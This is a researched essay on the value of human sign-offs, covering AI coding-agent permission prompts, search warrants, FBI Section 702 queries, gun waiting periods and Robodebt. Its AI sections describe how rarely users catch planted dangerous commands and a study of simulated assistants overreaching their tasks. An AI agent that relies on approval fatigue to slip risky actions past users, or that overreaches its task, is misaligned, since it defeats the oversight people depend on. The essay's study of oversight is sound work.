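# Benefits of human checkpoints beyond catching errors

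## What a sign-off without real review is, and why anyone would keep one

A checkpoint is a point at which an action cannot go ahead until a person approves it. Police officers usually need a judge's signature before they search a house. A bank may require a second employee to release a large payment, and an AI coding assistant may wait for its user to click "yes" before it runs a command. A sign-off is the recorded act of approval. The asker is the person or system that requests approval, and the signer is the person whose approval the asker needs.

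Hutchies' *Hold and Witness Points*, a page from an Australian construction firm's quality manual, defines a hold point as a stage beyond which work may not proceed without a designated person's authorisation. At a witness point, the designated person may inspect the work, but it can continue regardless. Only the hold point is a checkpoint, because it stops the work even if the inspector who comes doesn't inspect anything.

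The obvious purpose of a human checkpoint is to catch mistakes. That requires a substantive review, in which the signer examines the evidence and could refuse or change the action on its merits as a result. Many signers instead approve after little or no review. Most people call this rubber-stamping; a more neutral term is non-substantive sign-off. Such a sign-off is unlikely to catch many errors. Whether it lowers risk in some other way is much less clear, and the answer matters to anyone deciding what to do with a checkpoint that signers don't take seriously.

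According to the law firm Kegler Brown, California's rules on automated decisions treat a decision as having human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the technology's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. A sign-off that fails any of these conditions doesn't count, even if the signer studied every page but had no power to refuse.

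The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the United Kingdom, applies a similar test to hiring. Its *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a manager whose software sorts job candidates into green, amber and red. The manager was trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the greens, may read some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person made each one official. One signer at one checkpoint can therefore give real review to some cases and none to others, so it makes little sense to call the whole checkpoint genuine or empty.

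### How to tell

Auditors can rarely observe attention directly, so they rely on proxies, and the easiest to collect is time. A signer who approves a fifty-page file in eight seconds has not read it, but eight seconds may be plenty for a single sentence. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 34 people with no software background to allow or deny 18 actions by a simulated AI assistant during a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants spent about 142 seconds in total, just under eight seconds per prompt, and still blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions while allowing 94.1% of the necessary ones. Each prompt described the action in plain language and included the recipient, the data or the amount, so even a quick reader had most of the information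 they needed.

The approval rate, the share of requests that a signer approves, is easy to quote and hard to interpret. It depends on three quantities: the share of requests that are bad (*b*), the share of those bad requests that the signer stops, or catch rate (*c*), and the share of good requests that the signer refuses by mistake (*f*):

approval rate = 1 − [*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*]

A signer's approval rate alone doesn't show whether they review requests. Suppose 3% of requests are bad. A perfect signer, who stops all the bad requests and nothing else, approves 97%. A signer who refuses 3% of requests at random also approves 97%, but lets through 97% of the bad ones. If only one request in a thousand is bad, the perfect signer approves 99.9% and looks like a rubber stamp. Askers who expect scrutiny may also drop their weakest requests in advance, which raises the approval rate further.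 The ICO seems to have had this problem in mind in an early blog post. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the post said monitoring should flag human reviewers who routinely agree with the software and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its output. Both conditions matter, because routine agreement alone is only a reason to investigate.

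The catch rate is the figure we want, but measuring it requires knowing which requests were bad, and the surest way to know is to plant them. Even then, the rate depends on both the signer and the type of bad request. Yan's experiment included seven overreaching actions. People who decided on every action approved one of these, a public post announcing that the user was travelling, only 21% of the time. They approved another, a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, 88% of the time, though some of them may have been happy for the assistant to make the call.

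### A measured case: permission prompts in a coding tool

Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, writes and runs software on a developer's machine. Until August 2026, it asked users by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of those prompts. By the arithmetic above, this proves little, and Anthropic concedes that most of the commands are probably safe and routine. The figure also excludes actions that users had approved in advance. At some point, 62% of users have turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are text instructions that the machine executes directly.

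Anthropic also measured a catch rate, using 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about how they handled permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%.

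Testers blocked about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Approval fatigue, the phrase Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses for people gradually ceasing to pay attention to what they approve, may explain the decline. But it can't explain most of the missed commands, because about 83% of the early ones got through as well. Each tester met only one planted command, so the decline compares different people, and those who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been approving commands quickly from the start.

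The 13.6% figure may not carry over exactly to real work. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them more careless than a developer with a live database, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to justify a product change that replaces most of the prompts with an automated check. The worse people are at reviewing prompts, the stronger the case for that change. The company also made the judgement that the commands were clearly dangerous. The exact figure therefore deserves some suspicion, but the general finding that most of these testers were not reading would hold even after a fairly large correction.

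Developers describe themselves more favorably. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% believed they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using a fast tool.

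The large gap between Anthropic's 13.6% and Yan's 59.6% probably comes from how rare the bad prompts were and how they were worded, and has little to do with the kind of people involved. Yan's participants, who were not programmers, saw 18 prompts in plain words, more than a third of which were overreach. Anthropic's testers were professionals using a coding tool, and they met one bad prompt, written as a command, in a long run of ordinary ones. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) illustrates the wording problem with a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine even though approving it authorises whatever code is inside that script.

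Claude Code can present a plan for approval before a long task, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject more plans partly because they can see more of what they are approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and ranks plans and side-by-side file changes as the most informative, and a raw command on a single line, the usual form of prompt, as the least. Users may also regard planning as more their business than execution. Separate research by Anthropic attributes about 70% of the planning decisions in coding sessions to the user, but only 20% of the execution decisions. The 39% does not measure how often users catch errors, because a user who rejects a plan may just prefer to do the job another way. But it does show that people who approve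 nearly every command will still reject something when they understand it and care about the result.

### The case against, and the other jobs a signer might do

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, has made the best-known argument that sign-offs of this kind do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he holds that people cannot reliably perform the oversight that such policies assign to them. He argues that the policies therefore legitimise faulty tools, create a false sense of security, and let vendors and agencies shift blame for failures to front-line staff. If Green is right, anyone who wants to keep an empty sign-off has to name some other benefit that outweighs the false sense of security.

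Some reasons for keeping a sign-off without real review are bad ones. EPIC, an American privacy group, objected to the ICO's guidance because, it argued, an organisation could escape the rules on automated decisions by having a person press a button while the software made every decision that mattered. The ICO says that rubber-stamping has long not counted as human involvement under its guidance, and Parliament has since written the phrase "meaningful human involvement" into law. But when the ICO looked at recruitment, most of the employers believed they had meaningful human involvement, and the evidence indicated that in practice they did not.

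Better reasons exist. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, asked why lawmakers put a person into an algorithmic decision at all, and came up with nine roles that the person might play:

1. Corrective: fixing factual errors, fitting a general rule to an unusual case, or countering bias.
2. Resilience: taking over, or stopping everything, when the system breaks down.
3. Justificatory: giving reasons that the people affected can accept or contest.
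4. Dignitary: sparing those people the indignity of a verdict from a machine.
5. Accountability: being the one who bears legal or moral responsibility.
6. Stand-in: serving as proof that somebody has done something about the risks of automation.
7. Friction: slowing things down.
8. "Warm body": keeping a human in a job.
9. Interface: helping users deal with the system.

They complain that policymakers rarely say which of these they want. The literature seems no better. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, found that writers regularly invoke human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule.

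Vagueness matters because the roles require very different things of the signer. Corrective and resilience roles need a signer who notices things. Even poor review can help. An audit of a Michigan system that accused people of benefit fraud found that 93% of its fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those where a human had reviewed the case. A signer who is to justify decisions must understand how the system reached them but, as Crootof and colleagues point out, doesn't need the power to change them. The dignitary role is disputed. On one view, the mere presence of a human shows respect; on a weaker and more plausible view, the respect lies in what the human can do, such as hear an objection.

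The friction, stand-in and warm-body roles don't require a person to catch errors, and the interface role may not either. In the accountability role, a signer with the power, information, judgement and time to decide can fairly answer for the decision, but one who lacks them can still absorb the blame. Crootof and colleagues remark that a person with no power may be enough to serve as this kind of "liability sponge". Madeleine Elish's closely related term "moral crumple zone" describes a person who takes the blame for a system they could not really control.

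A sign-off role that survives without review does not necessarily make anyone safer. It may only keep someone employed or reassure the public. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when needed, and sensibly judges its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. Someone who signs unread requests is not overseeing anything by this definition, but the same test of effectiveness can be applied to the sign-off. A delay that gives people time to abandon a bad idea would pass, even if the signer never read the request.

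Of the nine roles Crootof and colleagues list, friction and accountability are the main candidates for what a sign-off without real review might still provide. Justification is close behind if someone has to write down their reasons. The list is meant to be illustrative, and it concerns people who supervise algorithms. When the request comes from another person, there are two more candidates. An official who wants to misuse a database might hesitate if a colleague has to sign, and the colleague, once asked, has a chance to refuse or to tell someone.

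### Three signers

Five benefits might remain even without real review: delay, a record, a named person who must answer, deterrence of deliberate misuse, and an opening for dissent. How many do remain should depend on what kind of person is signing without reading, and it helps to imagine three.

The automatic signer never reads and never refuses. A short script could do the job.

The reachable signer also approves requests without reading them, but would refuse one if someone sent a warning or if it looked plainly wrong at a glance. Many developers think of themselves this way. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But they might not notice a request they should refuse, given that 910 of Anthropic's 1,053 testers approved the planted command.

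The sampling signer picks a few requests at random, reads those properly and signs the rest without reading them. If this signer reads 5% of requests and recognises every bad one among them, the catch rate is only 5%. But if someone submits twenty bad requests, the chance that at least one gets read is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The three signers' approval records are almost identical. If each receives a thousand requests, one of which is bad in a subtle way that nobody has warned about, the automatic signer and the reachable signer approve all thousand, and the sampling signer does the same nineteen times out of twenty. Catch rates don't fully distinguish them either. Anthropic's 13.6% catch rate could mean that about one tester in seven reads everything and the rest read nothing, or that every tester reads about one prompt in seven. One planted command per tester isn't enough to show which.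 The difference would matter a great deal to an asker who always deals with the same signer.

Each benefit therefore has to be considered separately. Does a request wait any longer for an automatic signer than it would for no signer? How useful is a record that proves only that somebody clicked? Can an organisation hold a person to account for a file they never opened, and would the prospect of being held to account turn an automatic signer into a sampling one? Does a dishonest asker hold back when they can't tell which of the three kinds of signer they face? Five benefits and three kinds of signer give fifteen combinations, and the definitions settle only one: a signer who never refuses cannot dissent by refusing. The other fourteen depend on how askers and signers actually behave.

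## How having to ask permission changes what people ask for

A checkpoint can change behaviour before anyone reviews a request. People who know they will have to ask permission may drop their worst ideas or improve them first. Search warrants are a good place to look for this effect because American police apply for many of them and judges often spend very little time on each.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches, but officers carry out most searches without a warrant. The main sanction is that a court may later refuse to admit illegally obtained evidence. In *Taking Warrants Seriously*, Bar-Gill and Friedman (2012) argued that this threat deters officers poorly, because the rules are vague and a judge who knows that a search turned up drugs is reluctant to exclude them as evidence. They would require a warrant whenever the police have time to get one. Their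 case rests partly on the traditional argument that magistrates, the judges who issue warrants, have less reason than the police to favour a search. But they also claim that having to apply for a warrant would improve officers' own decisions, even if the magistrates were not very diligent.

### Expecting a refusal, and giving reasons

That claim combines two mechanisms with different premises. Political scientists call one of them anticipated reaction: people drop or improve requests because of how they expect the signer to respond. For warrants, the argument goes like this:

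1. An officer cannot lawfully search without the magistrate's signature.
2. Applying costs the officer time, and a refusal may cost more.
3. The officer believes that the magistrate would refuse some weak applications.
4. The officer therefore doesn't bother to submit applications that are likely to fail, and those searches never happen.

The other mechanism is the effect of giving reasons:

1. Officers make some bad searches out of haste, or because they think only about catching criminals, and not out of contempt for the law.
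2. A warrant application must state facts specific to the case. A stock phrase about suspected drugs is not enough.
3. People who have to explain a decision to someone else think harder about it and notice more of the objections.
4. Some officers will discover while writing that they have no good reason, and will drop the search.

Anticipated reaction needs some chance of refusal. Bar-Gill and Friedman illustrate this with applications whose strength runs from zero to ten, and a magistrate whose minimum lies somewhere between two and eight. The officer doesn't know where, but has no reason to submit anything below two. How much higher the officer aims depends on the cost of applying. If every minimum in that range is equally likely, an application of strength *s* succeeds with probability (*s* − 2)/6. An officer who values the search at *V*, and for whom an application costs *k*, will apply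 only if

(*s* − 2)/6 × *V* > *k*

The officer submits any case stronger than three when the burden of applying is a sixth of the search's value, but only cases stronger than five when it is half. Bar-Gill and Friedman concede that a high enough burden will also make officers give up justified searches.

With a magistrate who signs everything, called "Magistrate Easy", the probability of success is one whatever the strength, so *s* drops out and the officer applies whenever *V* exceeds *k*. The paperwork still discourages some searches, but only those the officer doesn't much care about. An officer who is keen on a baseless search will go ahead with it.

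A sampling signer, who properly reads 5% of requests, does a little better than Easy, the automatic signer from the previous section. A bad request still gets through 95% of the time, so a refusal would have to hurt the asker more than nineteen times as much as an approval helps to make asking not worthwhile. An officer who can rewrite the application and resubmit it loses far less than that from a refusal. This is why Bar-Gill and Friedman insist on assigning magistrates at random. If officers can't tell who will read an application, one strict magistrate also improves the applications that lenient colleagues sign.

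Giving reasons could help even under Magistrate Easy. The psychological research that Bar-Gill and Friedman cite is mostly encouraging. Litigants who had to list arguments for the other side became less self-serving and settled more often, and people who expected to justify a judgement were less overconfident and took more notice of evidence against their first impression. But some of the research found that people who have already committed to a position put their effort into defending it, and that people tend to shift their views towards the known views of whoever they must answer to. An officer who has decided to search may therefore write a better excuse and search anyway. New York police had to record their reasons for frisking people, and in more than 15% of cases those reasons were legally insufficient.

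The people in the experiments also expected an audience, and an officer who is sure that nobody will read the form has less reason to think. Bar-Gill and Friedman reply that a court may review the application later even if the magistrate skips it. Their best practical evidence comes from Pittsburgh, where a court-supervised settlement made the police follow a strict reporting scheme for searches. Searches fell sharply, and crime rates did not change meaningfully. Because the scheme didn't require warrants, the drop can't be attributed to magistrates. Officers may have thought again about whether to search, but they may equally have been avoiding paperwork.

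Neither mechanism does much to restrain people who ask in bad faith, such as officers who lie in a warrant application. Investigators concluded that this had happened with the warrant for Breonna Taylor's home in Louisville. Having to ask can even produce extra requests. Bar-Gill and Friedman mention officers who apply expecting a refusal, so that the magistrate takes the blame if the suspect goes on to commit a crime.

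### Warrants in Utah

de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, studied about 33,500 warrant applications that more than 3,200 officers sent to nearly 120 Utah judges over three years. The state's electronic system recorded when a judge opened each application and when the judge decided. Leaving aside the applications that officers withdrew, judges approved 93% on first submission and 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes, and judges opened, reviewed and approved one warrant in ten within sixty seconds.

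Many of these judges cannot have read everything they signed. Each extra 600 words in an affidavit, the officer's sworn statement of the facts, was associated with about one extra minute of review, a pace at least twice as fast as most adults read. The median affidavit among the one-minute approvals was about 1,000 words long, roughly the same as in the rest of the sample. One judge took 46 seconds to approve an application of nearly 2,700 words for a night-time entry without knocking.

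De Figueiredo and colleagues then read 231 approved warrants, chosen at random. As they had expected, most met the standard of probable cause, which is fairly low, but several had weak support or worse. In one case, officers who had found a stolen gun under a passenger's seat obtained a warrant for DNA from two suspects without explaining in the affidavit why they needed it. Another warrant covered everyone found at a house because officers had traced an illegal video to one internet account there.

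The researchers also read 40 of the one-minute warrants. Many of the faults were harmless, such as confusing prose or a search warrant that was clearly meant to be an arrest warrant. More seriously, several warrants gave officers broad access to phones and digital data on too few facts. One judge spent 39 seconds on an application with the wrong information in its boxes and signed a warrant for "a rose gold iPhone" with a clear case and a broken screen protector. The warrant named no owner, so in principle officers could have used it to seize any phone that matched the description.

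So the review was often perfunctory, yet the applications were mostly adequate. Self-screening would produce this pattern, but so would a low legal standard, and we cannot tell which is at work from the approval rate. Suppose officers in two towns each think of 100 searches, 20 of them improper. In the first town the magistrate is strict. Officers drop 18 of the improper searches, the magistrate refuses the other two, and the approval rate is 80 out of 82, or 97.6%. In the second town officers submit everything and a careless magistrate happens to catch two. The approval rate is 98%, but 18 improper searches go ahead instead of none. We would need to know which searches officers considered but never submitted to tell the towns apart.

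The Utah records contain some evidence about the premises, though nothing about those searches. Utah officers face a real chance of refusal, since judges turned down about 6% of first submissions. Some judges approved nearly everything, while colleagues in the same district approved less than 80%. Officers also withdrew about 4% of first submissions before a decision. They later resubmitted and won approval for about 70% of the refused or withdrawn applications. The researchers had the text of approved applications only, so they couldn't tell whether officers had strengthened these applications or just tried again.

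The most telling evidence comes from interviews in which several Utah officers told de Figueiredo and colleagues that they knew which judges to avoid, and recalled frequently holding back an application until a more favourable judge came on shift. They anticipated the judge's reaction, as Bar-Gill and Friedman predict, but changed when they asked rather than what they asked for. When people can choose who approves their requests, anticipating the reaction may do little except lead them to send their weakest requests to the least careful approver.

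### A court that approves almost everything

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which authorises spying on suspected foreign agents inside the United States, has approved a larger share of requests than Utah's judges. Over 33 years it granted 99.97% of the government's requests, and critics called it a rubber stamp. In 2013 Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, told senators that the court's questions or action had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters before it during one three-month period.

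Both figures can be true, because an application that the court sends back, narrows and then grants counts as a grant. The 24.4% is good evidence that somebody was reading the applications, but weaker evidence of the court's normal habits, since the judges were counting their own interventions in the summer of 2013, when they were under heavy criticism. Self-screening probably also matters, because only a special office in the Department of Justice may apply to the court, and the available accounts that Bar-Gill and Friedman cite describe it as extremely careful about what it submits. But an office that sends back investigators' weak requests is itself a diligent checkpoint, so the court's record can't show what would happen if nobody read the requests at any stage.

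### FBI searches for Americans

The closest thing to a before-and-after test comes from the FBI. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual court order. This includes messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and FBI staff can search the FBI's share of the collection for an American's name, email address or phone number. Each search must be for foreign intelligence, rest on specific facts and be reasonably narrow. For years staff broke these rules on a large scale, for instance by running searches on people arrested at protests in 2020 and on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

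The FBI then made searching harder, step by step. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Department of Justice's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, examined the results. The reported number of searches for Americans fell by more than 99% between 2021 and 2024. The 2025 figure comes from a Department of Justice letter that the legal website Just Security reported.

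| Twelve months to November | Reported searches for Americans | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | No major change; since 2019 staff had picked a reason from a menu or typed one |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Staff must opt in to search Section 702 data; a lawyer must approve batches of 100 or more searches; staff must write reasons in their own words |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Senior approval for searches on politicians, journalists and other sensitive subjects |
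| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties for repeated carelessness; reasons must come before the search; a lawyer must approve every batch |
| 2024 | 5,518 | With narrow exceptions for emergencies, a lawyer must approve every search for an American; officials audit all of them |
| 2025 | 7,413 | The FBI switches off a search tool that it had not been counting, then brings it back with counting |

The biggest fall in the FBI's searches of Section 702 data had little to do with permission. Until 2021 the FBI's systems searched this data by default, and many staff did so without realising it. The FBI then reversed the default, which didn't require anyone to ask permission, and the surveillance court called the change the only apparent explanation for a steep drop in searches over the following months. Measuring the fall from 2021 is misleading because one investigation into foreign hackers accounted for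 most of that year's spike, but searches still fell by 86% between 2020 and 2022.

Having to write out a reason seems to make people more careful about what they ask for. Department of Justice reviewers found that 9.4% of the FBI searches they examined in 2021 failed the legal standard. The share fell to 3.1% in 2022 and to under 1% in the year after April 2024. The reviewers thought that having to write a justification had helped by prompting staff to think about the standard before each search, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General agreed. The history of the requirement gives their view some support. From 2019, staff could satisfy it by choosing a ready-made reason from a menu, and widespread violations continued. In autumn 2021 the FBI made them write out the specific facts, and the failure rate fell. This is what we should expect if the benefit comes from composing a reason rather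 than having one on file.

The comparison is imperfect, however, because the new default had come in only a few months earlier, and removing accidental searches would also lower the failure rate. Some staff also avoided giving written reasons, so the requirement couldn't improve their judgement. Until September 2023, staff had to give reasons after running a search but before seeing the contents, and several reached the contents without entering any. One employee labelled an American as a foreigner to avoid the form.

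The effect of prior approval is easiest to see in batch searches, where a single bad decision could produce thousands of violations. Between 2019 and 2021 reviewers traced tens of thousands of improper searches to batches. The FBI approved 51 batches in the spring of 2022 and no more than ten in any quarter from September 2023, when a lawyer had to approve every one. Since then reviewers have found only two searches in batches that failed the legal standard. But in September 2023 the FBI also removed this data from a database whose batch function had caused many of the earlier problems, so again prior approval may not be the only cause.

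From April 2024, every search for an American needed prior approval unless it might help prevent death or serious injury. Over the following year, reviewers checked 9,089 searches, including repeats, and found 127 that broke some rule. Of these, 68 failed the legal standard: 37 because of typing errors, 13 because staff searched too broadly, and 18 because the facts were too weak. Most of these failures therefore happened after approval, when someone carried out the search incorrectly.

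The Inspector General gives no figure for how often the lawyers refused ordinary requests. Paul Abbate, the deputy director who handled the most sensitive ones until January 2025, said he reviewed each request in detail, sent some back for narrowing and refused several. Another witness remembered "two or three" refusals. The FBI records only the requests it approves, so an approval rate calculated from its files would be 100% however many Abbate refused.

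At least some of these signers were doing substantive review, so the FBI's experience is limited evidence about empty sign-offs. With an automatic signer, any part of the fall that came from the work of asking would remain, but any part that came from the lawyers' judgement, or from staff expecting them to use it, would disappear.

### Fewer bad searches, or just fewer searches

FBI and Department of Justice witnesses attributed the fall to the burden of writing a justification and filling in a long approval form, weariness with audits, and fear of punishment. They did not list an expectation that the lawyer would say no, so in terms of the formula above, they were describing a greater burden of asking rather than a lower chance of success. Many searches return nothing, and some staff apparently decided that, as witnesses put it, the "juice is not worth the squeeze". Colleagues spoke of "FISA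 jail", although only six of the more than 800 cases that the FBI had judged by November 2024 ended in a finding of negligence.

The effort of asking permission discourages the searches that staff care least about, which are not necessarily the improper ones. A rough calculation suggests that most of the searches that disappeared were lawful. Reported searches fell by about 114,000 between 2022 and 2024. If the 3.1% failure rate applied to all 119,383 searches in 2022, only about 3,700 of them were improper, so at least 110,000 of the lost searches would have met the legal standard. The reviewers checked only a sample, which was not limited to searches for Americans. But even if the true failure rate was five times higher, more than 95,000 of the lost searches would have met the standard.

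Several witnesses feared that the FBI was now missing critical threats. Their fear is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Neither the FBI nor the DOJ Office of the Inspector General has analysed why searches fell, and nobody who runs searches said they were reluctant themselves, only that they had heard colleagues were. A lawful search may also be useless, and each search that doesn't happen spares an American an intrusion. Still, the FBI's leaders were worried enough to remind staff to run the searches they needed.

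The numbers are open to objections. Several reforms arrived close together, so the Inspector General did not try to measure the effect of each. The government also changed how it counts. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* argues against relying on the figures and says that the reported number used to cover every search but now comes closer to the number of Americans searched for. The older method gave up to 3.4 million for 2021 and about 200,000 for 2022. The table has lower figures for those years, which suggests that it uses the newer method throughout, so this objection mainly affects people who mix the two series.

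The third objection, that the search counts are incomplete, is more serious. One FBI system had a filter that let staff pick out people who had been in contact with a foreign target and read their messages. The Department of Justice noticed the filter in August 2024 and eventually concluded that using it counted as a search. The FBI had not recorded those searches, and staff had probably run them without approval or written reasons. Just Security points out that this leaves the true totals for 2024 and 2025 unknown. Department reviewers thought most of the uncounted searches would have met the legal standard, because each one narrowed a search that staff had already made, but they had no records to check.

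The filter could have hidden a shift from searches that required permission to searches that didn't, but nothing in the Inspector General's account suggests that staff used it for that purpose. The 2025 figure is also mildly reassuring. The FBI switched the filter off early that year and later brought it back with the normal prompts and records, so the gap was closed for most of the year. If staff had been running tens of thousands of searches through the filter and had needed the results, we might expect the official count to jump. It rose by about 1,900, although some staff may have stopped running those searches once they had to ask permission.

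Before a vote on renewing Section 702 in April 2026, Just Security argued that Congress should require a warrant for these searches, partly because a warrant requirement would cure excessive caution. An agent with a weak case would risk only a refusal from the judge, not a disciplinary inquiry. That would probably bring back some useful searches, but by Bar-Gill and Friedman's reasoning it would also bring weaker applications, because people who lose little from a refusal will ask for more. It would then matter more whether the judge reads each application.

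## Delay and limits on volume

A judge who signs search warrants without reading them still has to open and sign each file, so each search starts slightly later and the judge can approve only so many in a shift. A checkpoint can have one of these effects with little or none of the other. If every gun buyer has to wait five days, each gun arrives late, but shops can sell as many guns a week as before. If a single clerk spends three minutes on each payment, a payment that arrives at a quiet moment waits only three minutes, but the office can release no more than 800 in a forty-hour week. When payments arrive faster than the clerk can sign them, a queue forms and the wait grows.

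### When waiting helps

A delay prevents harm only if something changes in the meantime. An official who holds every unjustified fine for a week and then posts it only postpones the harm.

While a request waits for approval, the requester may calm down or reconsider. New information may arrive, such as a call from a customer who has noticed a strange payment, or someone else may hear of the plan and step in. Giving an impulse time to pass should help even if the signer approves requests automatically. Information and outside help are useful only if they reach someone who will act on them, so the customer's call won't help if the clerk releases the payment anyway.

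Suppose a share *b* of requests are bad, each bad one does harm *H* if it goes ahead, and the wait gives a chance *p* that someone drops or stops it. If the wait costs each good request *k*, it is worth having when

*b* × *p* × *H* > (1 − *b*) × *k*

If one request in a thousand would do $1 million of damage, and a wait stops 5% of those, the wait is worthwhile as long as it causes less than about $50 of inconvenience per good request. If nobody can learn or do anything during the wait, it stops no harmful requests and isn't worth even a small inconvenience.

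### Handgun waiting periods

Some American states make handgun buyers wait, typically two to seven days, before they can collect the gun. The wait requires no judgment from an official, so it resembles a checkpoint where approval is automatic but slow.

*Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) used every change in state waiting-period laws between 1970 and 2014 to compare how gun deaths changed in states that adopted a waiting period with how they changed elsewhere. The comparison adjusted for background-check laws, poverty, alcohol consumption, age and several other factors. Waiting periods were associated with about 17% fewer gun homicides, or roughly 36 fewer a year in an average state.

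States that choose a waiting period may be changing in other ways too, so Luca and colleagues also studied a case where the federal government imposed one. From February 1994 to November 1998, the Brady Act required a five-day wait in 19 states that would not otherwise have had one. The estimated drop in gun homicides was again 17%. Killings by other means did not change significantly, which suggests that people were not just switching weapons.

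The Brady wait was meant to give local police time for a background check, so it was not purely a delay. Luca and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the wait from that of the check, which is possible because some states had checks without a wait, but the estimated effect of the checks varied with the statistical model.

Later work casts doubt on the homicide result. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024) estimates that, from the fifth year after a waiting-period law, the gun homicide rate is 0.99 times what it would be without the law, with a 95% interval of 0.87 to 1.14. A 17% fall would be 0.83, which is outside that interval. The Brady waits lasted less than five years, so both findings could be right if the effect fades. But it is hard to see why it would, since each new angry buyer faces the same wait.

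The evidence on suicide is also weak, but it has held up a little better. Luca and colleagues found 7–11% fewer gun suicides over the full period, but that result did not hold when they allowed each state its own long-term trend. Some of their models also suggested that a few people switched to other methods. The 2024 estimate is a fall of only 2%, with an interval that includes zero change. But *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* says that waiting periods may reduce gun suicides, though the evidence on homicides is limited, and *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* cites a literature review that found "moderate evidence" of fewer gun suicides.

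A small effect on suicide therefore seems more likely than a 17% cut in homicide. It would also fit the theory, because suicidal impulses often pass. But an official who asks for a warrant or a payment is rarely acting on impulse, and a ten-second review would be too short for an impulse to pass. The gun studies looked at waits of several days, so they provide very little evidence about the effect of a quick signature.

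### Slowing machines on purpose

Much shorter delays can work if the opportunity to do harm is also short. *Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) collects examples of computer systems that their designers deliberately slowed down. One is IEX, an American stock exchange that sends all its orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which adds 350 microseconds. The delay is meant to stop very fast traders from getting in ahead of other people's orders, and is too short for anyone to reconsider a trade. Those traders say IEX is the one being unfair.

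Ohm and Frankle suggest a similar idea for face recognition, called a "server on Mars". If an app took four minutes to identify a stranger in the street, a stalker would usually get the answer too late to use it, while someone sorting holiday photos would hardly mind the wait.

The iPhone's passcode lock uses delays to limit how many guesses someone can make. In the version Ohm and Frankle describe, the first four wrong guesses cause no delay. The fifth locks the phone for a minute, the sixth for five minutes, the seventh and eighth for fifteen minutes each, and the ninth for an hour. A forgetful owner may wait a minute, but someone who makes nine wrong guesses waits 96 minutes. At one guess an hour, a thief would need more than a year to try all 10,000 four-digit codes. The delays fall mostly on people who guess too often, whereas a checkpoint that treats every request alike slows honest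 and dishonest people equally.

A person can also slow a system down and limit its volume. Crootof and colleagues mention that regulators could require human approval of individual high-frequency trades. Someone who took one second over each trade would add nearly 3,000 times IEX's delay and limit the system to 3,600 trades an hour, even if they knew nothing about shares. But Ohm and Frankle point out that too short a delay achieves nothing and too long a delay makes a system unusable. The right length is harder to get with a person than with a timer, which a designer can set precisely, because a person's pace depends on how bored they are.

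### Robodebt and the loss of a limit

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a limit on volume disappears. Centrelink, the country's welfare agency, compares the income people declare with the income their employers report to the tax office. The comparison produced about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman. Staff could investigate only about 20,000, so they chose those with the highest risk.

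The scale changed with a new online system, which generated about 20,000 letters a week once it was in full use, from September 2016. That figure comes from *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a paper by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues on the Ombudsman's staff. LSJ, a legal magazine, puts the figure at more than 20,000 in its account of the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme.

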